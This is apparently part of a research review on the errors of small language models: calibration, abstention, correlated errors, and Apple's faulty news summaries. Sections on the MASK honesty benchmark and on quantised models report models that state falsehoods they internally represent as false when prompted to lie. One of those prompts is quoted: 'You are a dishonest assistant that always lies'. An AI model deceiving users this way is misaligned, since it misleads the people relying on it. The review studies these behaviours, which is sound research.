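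Graham and colleagues give approximate formulas for the general case. Let g be the share of answers that are right, m the share that match the model's most common answer, and L a constant of about 27.6 (minus the natural logarithm of a trillionth). Then:

- error ≈ (1 − g)L
- bias ≈ (m − g)L
- variance ≈ (1 − m)L

Whenever the most common answer is right, m equals g and the bias vanishes. The table compares the two versions of error-incoherence with the flip rate, which is how often an answer differs from the model's most common one. (These flips occur between runs of one model, not between a model and its compressed copy.)

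| Ten answers (A is right) | Error-incoherence, squares | Error-incoherence, logarithms | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 A, 1 B | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| 1 A, 9 B | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 1 A, 4 B, 3 C, 2 D | 39% | 66% | 60% |

The first two models change their answers equally often, yet their error-incoherence differs by a factor of about nine. The third changes its answer six times as often as the first and has a lower score.

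Hägele and colleagues report that squared distances gave similar trends, but the difficulty remains. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. With squared distances, its variance is 2p(1 − p) and its error is 2(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is the ratio of the two, which is p, so its errors appear less consistent the more often it is right.

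The same thing happens when researchers combine many questions, because they divide the total variance by the total error. In the logarithmic version, this ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. On each question they usually get right, the small model gives two wrong answers out of ten and the large model gives one. On every other question, each model repeats one wrong answer all ten times.

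| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions usually right | 60 | 90 |
| Questions always wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one, out of 1,000 | 120 | 90 |
| Wrong answers, out of 1,000 | 520 | 190 |
| Error-incoherence | 23% | 47% |

The large model changes its answers less often, but its error-incoherence is twice as high because it has far fewer repeated errors.

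Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data: the flip rate, the entropy of the answers, how often two answers to the same question disagree, and how often a model misses a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They also fell on the science questions.

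The two sets of results measure different things. Small models contradict their own usual answers more often, but one-off slips can still make up a smaller share of their wrong answers, as in the example. There, a majority vote would remove all 120 of the small model's slips but leave its other 400 wrong answers. Error-incoherence roughly indicates how much voting would help, but it is a poor measure of how erratic a model is.

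The score is an imprecise measure even of slips. Graham and colleagues made up answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code, in which a higher score means less consistent answers. Four right answers and five wrong ones, with the wrong ones split three and two between the other options, scored 0.997. An even split between all three options scored 0.940, so a model with a slight tendency to be right was scored as less consistent than one that guessed.

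Hägele and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to this analysis. They had responded to earlier critics in the comments on LessWrong, where one member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also stressed that the measure describes the relative contribution of variance, not the overall error rate. That distinction answers part of the later criticism, but it does not explain why guessing should score lower than being right slightly more often than chance. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" in their online summary.

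### Whether different models make the same errors

Even if a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, another model may give a different one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both had missed.

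| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected figure is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options.

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the Helm results. For two models from different companies, it gives an estimated agreement of about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average and about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The corresponding gap on the Hugging Face leaderboard is only about five percentage points.

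Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would both be right 49% of the time if their answers were independent. They would both be wrong 9% of the time, and a third of those wrong answers would match. Their expected agreement is therefore 49% + 3% = 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, their similarity is

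(0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option, so two models that both rate two options as almost equally likely do not count as opposites because their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared each model with others in its band, excluding those from the same developer. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

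Question difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend toward more similar errors in more accurate models. Accurate models miss only hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially tempting, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause. If three of 100 questions have the wrong answer marked as right, two models that answer every question correctly will each score 97% and agree on all three "errors". The same three questions would be a small share of a weaker model's errors. Neither measure can distinguish a faulty key from a shared mistake.

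The results suggest that a weak model's wrong answers are harder to predict from another model's answers than a strong model's are. They don't support the idea that small language models all fall back on the same simple rule, as Charton's networks did for greatest common divisors, because then the weaker models should have agreed more. But weak models still chose the same wrong options more often than chance, so some questions must lead many of them to the same wrong answer.

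The short lists of options also make agreement more likely than in Li's test, where models answered freely and rarely gave the same wrong answer.

Agreement between models does not show how consistent each model is. Two list machines with different lists are each perfectly consistent, yet neither helps to predict the other's errors. Suppose instead that two models have the same tendency on some question, each choosing B 60% of the time and C 40%. One answer from each will match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, the same rate as for two answers from one of the models. Low agreement can therefore mean either that models have different fixed errors or that each one varies from run to run. Kim and colleagues had one published answer per model for each question, so their data cannot separate these two cases.

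### Where the wrong answers go

Studies of image recognition also look for patterns in errors, using a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often a system gave each possible answer for each true category. Two systems with the same accuracy can have very different tables. One might mistake dogs for many other animals, while the other, when it misclassifies a dog, almost always labels it a cat.

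In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared people and neural networks that sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. There were 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, low contrast or rotation. For each pair of categories, they checked whether people or networks mistook one for the other more often than the reverse. For example, if a network labels 20% of dogs as cats but only 6% of cats as dogs, the difference is 14 percentage points.

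Networks showed a difference in fewer category pairs than people did (54% versus 71%), but their differences were larger, averaging about 14 points versus four. The networks' errors thus went mostly in one direction, into a few categories. Three standard networks had this pattern even though their accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

The categories that received the most errors changed with the type of distortion. A score for how consistently the same category received the most errors was between 0.21 and 0.46 for the networks, compared with 0.73 for people. Someone who knew the type of distortion could therefore guess a network's wrong answers with some success, but would need a different guess for each type.

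An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), used confusion matrices to estimate how human observers and 18 networks trade accuracy for information. The paper draws on rate-distortion theory, which also describes how errors rise when a memory is too small for its facts. In most of the networks, the trade-off was steeper and more abrupt than in people, even at similar accuracy. The network CLIP, for example, was about as accurate as people, but its trade-off was more abrupt.

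Both studies compare people with networks, so neither shows what happens as a network gets smaller. But the method needs only a record of right and wrong answers by category, so researchers could apply it to a family of models of different sizes.

### What else differs between sizes

Models of different sizes usually also differ in other ways that can change their errors. Developers may train a small model on different data, or tune it differently after the main training. They may also distill it from a larger model, in which case it can pick up some of the larger model's errors. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer partly to avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more when wrong if they shared a company or base architecture. In an extreme case, two Llama models with 70 and 90 billion parameters agreed on 97% of the questions that both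 missed, because the larger one was an extended version of the smaller.

Tuning can make a model less consistent without changing its size. Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times and used another language model to sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen commercial models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 tuned on examples of insecure code averaged about 2.4. This version also got worse at school mathematics. Most of the other tuned versions did not, but several of those still contradicted themselves more than the original model did.

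Training data can have a similarly large effect. Caglar and colleagues compared versions of one image network, ResNet-50, trained on different kinds of distorted pictures. The average directional difference between confused categories was three percentage points for versions trained on a single type of distortion, 2.5 for versions trained on a mixture of noise-like distortions, and at least 12 for versions trained from scratch on distorted pictures. This gap is about as large as the one between people and standard networks, even though all the versions had the same design and size.

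Only the optimiser experiment varied network size while holding the training data fixed, and its largest network had five million parameters. Nobody has published an equivalent test for language models, with several seeds at each size and a record of every wrong answer.

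## Confidence, truthfulness and failures of small models in use

Most people who use a small language model see only its answers, so they can't tell what pattern its errors follow. They need some sign that an answer may be wrong. Small models often give no such sign, but that doesn't make them dishonest.

A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is wrong. It is also overconfident if it reports 95% confidence in that answer and only half of its answers with that rating are right. The answer is dishonest only if the model internally represents Canberra as the capital and outputs "Sydney" anyway. A small model that never stored the fact can be wrong and overconfident without being dishonest.

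Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, add that a lie must aim to make someone believe the false statement. Their test uses only the model's outputs. They ask the model a neutral question three times, treat a consistent answer as its belief, and then give it a reason to contradict that belief, for instance in a press statement. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty fell (−0.60).

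Part of that fall may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of questions on which a model does not lie, and by this definition a model cannot lie where it has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has beliefs about 500 of 1,000 questions and lies about half of them, while a large one has beliefs about 900 and lies about 40% of them. The small model tells 250 lies and the large one 360, so the small model gets the better honesty score (75% against 64%), although it lies about a larger share of the questions on which it has beliefs.

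*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also reports that larger open models are usually more accurate but not consistently more honest. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate than the similarly sized Qwen2.5 7B (64.4% against 50.1%) but slightly less honest (56.2% against 60.1%).

### High confidence at every size

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models came from three families and had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The questions came from a school science set and from TruthfulQA, where the wrong options match common misconceptions.

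The median rating was between 80 and 100 for every model on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this level, not because they expressed more doubt. The Qwen2.5 family shows this trend.

| Parameters | Science: right | Science: calibration error | TruthfulQA: right | TruthfulQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.50 | 22.4% | 0.63 |
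| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.21 | 42.9% | 0.41 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.23 | 59.0% | 0.39 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.04 | 69.2% | 0.21 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.02 | 78.5% | 0.13 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. Only a third of the smallest model's answers to the science questions were right, and its calibration error of 0.50 implies that its average confidence was roughly 83%.

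Larger models are not better calibrated on every task. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on questions about medical images. Their main measure of confidence was how often 20 sampled answers to the same question agreed. From the smallest Qwen3-VL model to the largest, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and confidence from 86% to 95%, so confidence stayed about 30 percentage points above accuracy.

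A company or developer that builds a model into a product can correct the model's level of confidence afterwards. One common method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides them by a positive constant and converts the result back. Positive log-odds stay positive, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50%. The method therefore can't calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but only 22% accurate.

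Another method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of the model's confidence by one constant and adds a second. With constants of 0.5 and −2.4, for example, 90% confidence becomes 21% and 80% becomes 15%. In Shen's tests, Platt scaling cut the smallest Qwen model's calibration error on the science questions from 0.50 to 0.02. But it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so if that order was uninformative before the correction, it is still uninformative afterwards.

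### Overconfident answers in the right order

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUROC and calibration are separate, as two imaginary models with the same five ratings show.

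| Stated confidence | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Right | Right |
| 94% | Right | Right |
| 90% | Wrong | Right |
| 86% | Wrong | Right |
| 82% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Average: 90% | 40% right | 80% right |

The small model is overconfident by 50 percentage points and the large one by 10. Both still have a perfect ranking score, because each rates every right answer above every wrong one. A deployer who accepted only answers rated above 92% would get two right answers and no errors from the small model. Conversely, a model that rates every answer at 40% and gets 40% right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help to find the errors.

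Real models rank their answers much less well. In Shen's study, models with fewer than two billion parameters had ranking scores between 0.48 and 0.53, so their stated confidence was useless for choosing which answers to trust. The largest Qwen model had the best score, 0.66. Accuracy did not guarantee a good ranking, since a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters got 89% of the science questions right but scored only 0.51.

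Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, found more useful information in small models by measuring confidence differently. In their simplest method, a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct. The researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts instead of asking it for a number. They compared five models, from Ministral with three billion parameters to GPT-4.1. The simplest method gave the following results for Ministral and GPT-4.1.

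| Questions | GPT-4.1: right | Ministral: right | GPT-4.1: ranking score | Ministral: ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 56% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Medical exams | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The small model's ranking was about as good on general knowledge and medicine, but clearly worse on TruthfulQA. The researchers also tried eight other methods. With the best method for each model, Ministral scored higher on general knowledge (0.72 to 0.62) and medicine (0.74 to 0.67), but lower on TruthfulQA (0.62 to 0.71). Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results makes all of these scores somewhat higher than a deployer should expect.

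Models with equal ranking scores may not be equally good at judging their own answers. A weak model fails many questions on which its probabilities are obviously spread out, so those errors are easy to spot. A strong model gets more of those questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder to tell from its right answers.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model might assign two answers probabilities of 0.97 and 0.91 of being right but state "95" for both, so that only the probabilities show which answer is more likely to be right. The studies also used different models and questions, so how they measured confidence may not explain the whole difference. Either way, a deployer who can read only a small model's text has a weaker warning signal than one who can read its probabilities.

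### Declining to answer

If a model's confidence is informative, the model or the software around it can abstain when confidence is low. The obvious approach is to tell the model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *I-CALM* with questions about little-known facts. After each abstention, they made the model guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been wrong.

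The same instruction had very different effects on different models. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, too few to be useful as a question-answering system. GPT-5 mini answered 29%. It withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also more than half of the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% and withheld 47% of its wrong answers.

Zong and colleagues then stated a scoring rule in the prompt, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. The rule therefore implies a threshold of 0.7, which the word "unsure" does not specify. They also asked for a confidence rating and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence.

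Llama's abstentions were better targeted with this prompt than with a cut-off on its stated confidence that let through the same number of answers. For GPT-5 mini, the cut-off was slightly better. The method is easy to try because it only adds payoffs to the prompt and requires no training, but its effect on a particular model is hard to predict.

In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used a fixed rule to decide when a model abstained, instead of leaving the choice to the model. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an extra option the second time. If the answer changed in any way, they counted it as an abstention. They tested four models with two to eight billion parameters on four sets of 100 questions.

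On average, wrong answers fell from about 40 per hundred questions to 20, but about nine right answers were also withheld. Offering "I don't know" from the start removed only about two wrong answers per hundred. The models seldom chose that option. On one hard question set, for example, two of Qwen's wrong answers changed to "I don't know" and 21 changed to other options.

The method helped most where a model was weakest. It did not help Qwen on common-sense questions, where about 85% of its answers were already right. The study did not compare the method with sampling several answers to the unchanged question, which might reveal many of the same unstable answers, so it's unclear how much the extra option matters.

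### Why asking again misses repeated errors

Asking a model the same question again, like voting, helps only if the answers differ. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital looks as reliable as one that always gives the correct answer, Canberra.

Tan and colleagues measured how much the performance of error detectors depends on whether a model's errors vary between samples or repeat. One method, semantic entropy, draws several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread across groups. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the method's ranking score was 0.88 when the errors varied but only 0.46 when the model gave the same error every time. Across four models and two question sets, the scores for repeated errors were between 0.36 and 0.54.

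A detector based on disagreement can score below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, because it gives every repeated error the lowest possible level of suspicion. Right answers can tie with these errors but can't be rated less suspicious. If 80% of the right answers also show no disagreement, the detector earns half a point for each of those ties and nothing for the rest, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

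Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied from one answer to the next became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Asking the same question again should therefore catch a larger share of a small model's errors than of a large one's, though it still misses the repeated ones.

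Confidence scores don't necessarily identify errors, because a model that is short of memory can give some false claims the same score as its facts. A second model may help if it makes different errors. Tan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect errors from a model's internal activity. For the repeated errors of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on the model's own activity had a ranking score of 0.83. Adding a probe on a Llama model that read the same answers raised the score to 0.85 with a three-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the probes requires answers already labelled right or wrong.

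### Do quantised models lie?

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, most of them both at 16 bits and after quantisation to four or two bits. The models had to label simple statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" or "The giant anteater is a fish", as true or false.

With a neutral instruction, 4-bit storage made little difference to most results. Storage at 2 bits did more damage, at least in the smaller models.

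| Model and storage | Plain statements: right | Statements with "not": right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 bits | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits (two methods) | 95.1%, 96.8% | 91.8%, 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 bits (two versions) | 85.1%, 68.5% | 92.0%, 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2 bits | 97.2% | 94.8% |

These are ordinary errors, since nothing in the task encouraged a false answer. Fu and colleagues then put one of 18 instructions before each statement. Six called for honesty, six were neutral and six called for falsehoods, for example "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." The models' answers were stable and mostly accurate with the honest and neutral instructions. With the deceptive ones, the models often labeled true statements as false and false ones as true.

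The truth could still be read from the models' internal activity. The researchers trained probes on the activity just before the answer and tested them on topics left out of the training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfectly accurate in the upper layers, whether the instruction asked for truth or lies and whether the model used 16 or 4 bits.

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Here, though, the model must use the information to obey the instruction to answer wrongly. A model that could not tell true statements from false ones would be right about half the time on a balanced set, whatever the instruction. To be wrong nearly every time, a model has to identify the right label and output the other one.

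The answers are therefore false statements about something the models represent correctly, which resembles lying. But the instruction openly asked for a lie, and a model can follow it without aiming to mislead the person who wrote it, so it is more natural to call this obedience to a bad instruction. A user who doesn't see the instruction could still be deceived, for instance if a deployer hid it in a product.

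The study also does not show that quantisation makes models more susceptible to deceptive instructions. Its abstract calls quantised models "very susceptible", but the instructions also worked on the 16-bit originals. Fu and colleagues leave open how quantisation affects susceptibility. To find out, researchers would have to give the same misleading instructions to an original and its quantised copy, and count the statements on which they mislead only the copy. Subtler prompts would be more informative than an order to lie. Fu and colleagues suggest questions such as "Some people believe [false claim], what do you think?"

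A separate test used TruthfulQA without instructing the models to lie. Llama 3.1 8B's written answers were truthful 60.1% of the time at 16 bits and 59.6% or 59.2% at four bits, depending on the quantization method. The older Llama 2 13B lost about three percentage points. These losses are small, and the measure is imperfect because a model could score 100% by always answering "I have no comment".

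### False summaries on Apple devices

In December 2024, Apple's software for summarising news sent some iPhone users a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert was a summary of BBC news and appeared under the BBC's name. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the feature also misrepresented headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The software developer Willison (2024) noted that the feature had turned a headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested".

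In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. A spokesperson told Silicon Republic (2025) that the company was preparing improvements for a later software update. Summaries for other apps continued, in italics to set them apart. Heise's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that the news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes their warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines".

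Summaries of other messages also contained errors. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (March 2025) describes an email about an order for "4 dollars and 27 cents" that was summarized as a $427 order. A receipt for two bicycle rides was summarized as three rides with a wrong total. These are one user's examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

The available evidence does not show whether model size caused the false headlines. Willison understood that a three-billion-parameter model on the phone wrote them, but Apple did not explain in its public statement what went wrong. A headline is already a summary, and shortening it further can easily remove the word that makes it true, such as "warrant". Nobody has published a comparison in which a larger model with the same training summarised the same alerts.

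Low precision is another possible cause of the false headlines. Apple stores the 2025 version of its on-device model at two bits per weight, after quantisation-aware training (Apple, 2025). After compression and some further tuning, the model's score fell by about 4.6% on a mathematics test and rose by 1.5% on a general knowledge test. This suggests a modest loss, but neither test measures the accuracy of summaries, and the false headlines came from an earlier version of the model.

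AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) found a more regular kind of error when Apple's on-device model summarized ambiguous texts. In one group of more than 70,000 cases, a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different professions. A faithful summary would keep the ambiguity, but 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one of the two, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes.

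In another 900 cases, the texts mentioned two people without making clear which of them a statement described. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives an example in which one of two clients had tested positive. The summary attributed the result to the client described as gay. Apple's model invented such a link 15% of the time, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype.

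These errors are partly systematic. Someone who knows the stereotype can predict the direction of most of them, though not which of the 900 texts will produce one. Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters made up a link in only 6% of the same cases, and 59% of those links followed a stereotype. Gemma is the smaller model, so having only three billion parameters can't by itself explain Apple's higher rate. Size may still matter, because the two models also differ in training, tuning and precision.

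AI Forensics used the access that Apple gives to app developers. Apple sometimes adds separate tuning for individual features, so the summaries on a lock screen may have a different error rate. In June 2026, Apple announced new on-device models, including another with three billion parameters and one with 20 billion that uses only one to four billion at a time. Human graders preferred the new small model on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor on 23.3%. These preferences do not measure whether the new model invents fewer facts in summaries.

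### Matching the safeguard to the error

A deployer can do something about each of these error patterns, but a safeguard that works for one may do nothing for another.

| Error pattern | Useful safeguard | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on a recognisable type of input | Targeted tests, then limits on that input | Types of input that nobody tested |
| Facts the model has not stored | Retrieval from a trusted source | Misreadings of the retrieved text |
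| Answers that change between runs | Repeated sampling, with abstention on disagreement | Errors that recur every time |
| Repeated errors without a known pattern | Referral to a larger model or a person | Errors that the deployer has no reason to refer |

Targeted tests matter because average accuracy can hide failures on rare types of input. Suppose 1% of messages contain a price written in words, and a model gets half of those wrong. Those errors lower its overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, and a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten such prices. A deployer could write 300 messages with prices in words. If the model got all of them right, the deployer could be 95% confident that its error rate on such messages is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

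The test also needs checking, since Shen found that in one version of TruthfulQA the right option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always picked the first option would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing the models.

When a model fails on a recognisable type of input, the simplest solution is not to use it for that type. Apple did this when it withdrew summaries for news apps. Users lost little because the phone could show the original alert instead, and most summaries have an original that can be shown in the same way. Apple also advises developers that its on-device model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

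For questions about facts, a developer can let the model call a tool that looks up the answer. The pruning experiments support this approach, since removing weights impaired models' recall of facts before it impaired their ability to find answers in a passage. But retrieval can't prevent every error. The model that produced the false news alerts had the headlines in its input. Apple's tools can also force an output into a fixed format, such as a date or a price, but a valid date can still be the wrong one.

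Repeated sampling requires at least one extra run per question, which takes time and battery power on a phone. It suits answers that software can compare directly, such as a multiple-choice option or a number. Two summaries with different wording may mean the same thing, so comparing them takes another model or a more complicated program.

Many products can refer inputs from a small model to a larger one. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* describes how an app can switch between the on-device model and larger models in the cloud. Deciding when to switch is difficult. If the small model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, a confidence threshold will refer many right answers and keep many wrong ones. Referring whole types of input avoids that problem, provided the deployer knows which types cause errors.

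For each of 22 combinations of model and task, Shen used 200 labelled questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the model's error rate would be at most 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Only three combinations had one. With these thresholds, Qwen2.5 14B could answer 99.8% of the science questions and 43.6% of TruthfulQA, and the 7B version could answer 93.3% of the science questions. The models had to refer the rest.

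No combination qualified for a limit of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, a model that answered all 200 could make at most 12 errors, or 6%, and still pass. Qwen2.5 14B got about 8% of the science questions wrong, so it would usually fail the check even though its true error rate was below the limit.

A threshold from one task can be badly wrong for another. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, Llama 3.1 8B by about 30 percentage points. The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the 200 in the sample. It also applies only to the version of the model that the deployer tested, because quantising the model again can change some of its answers.
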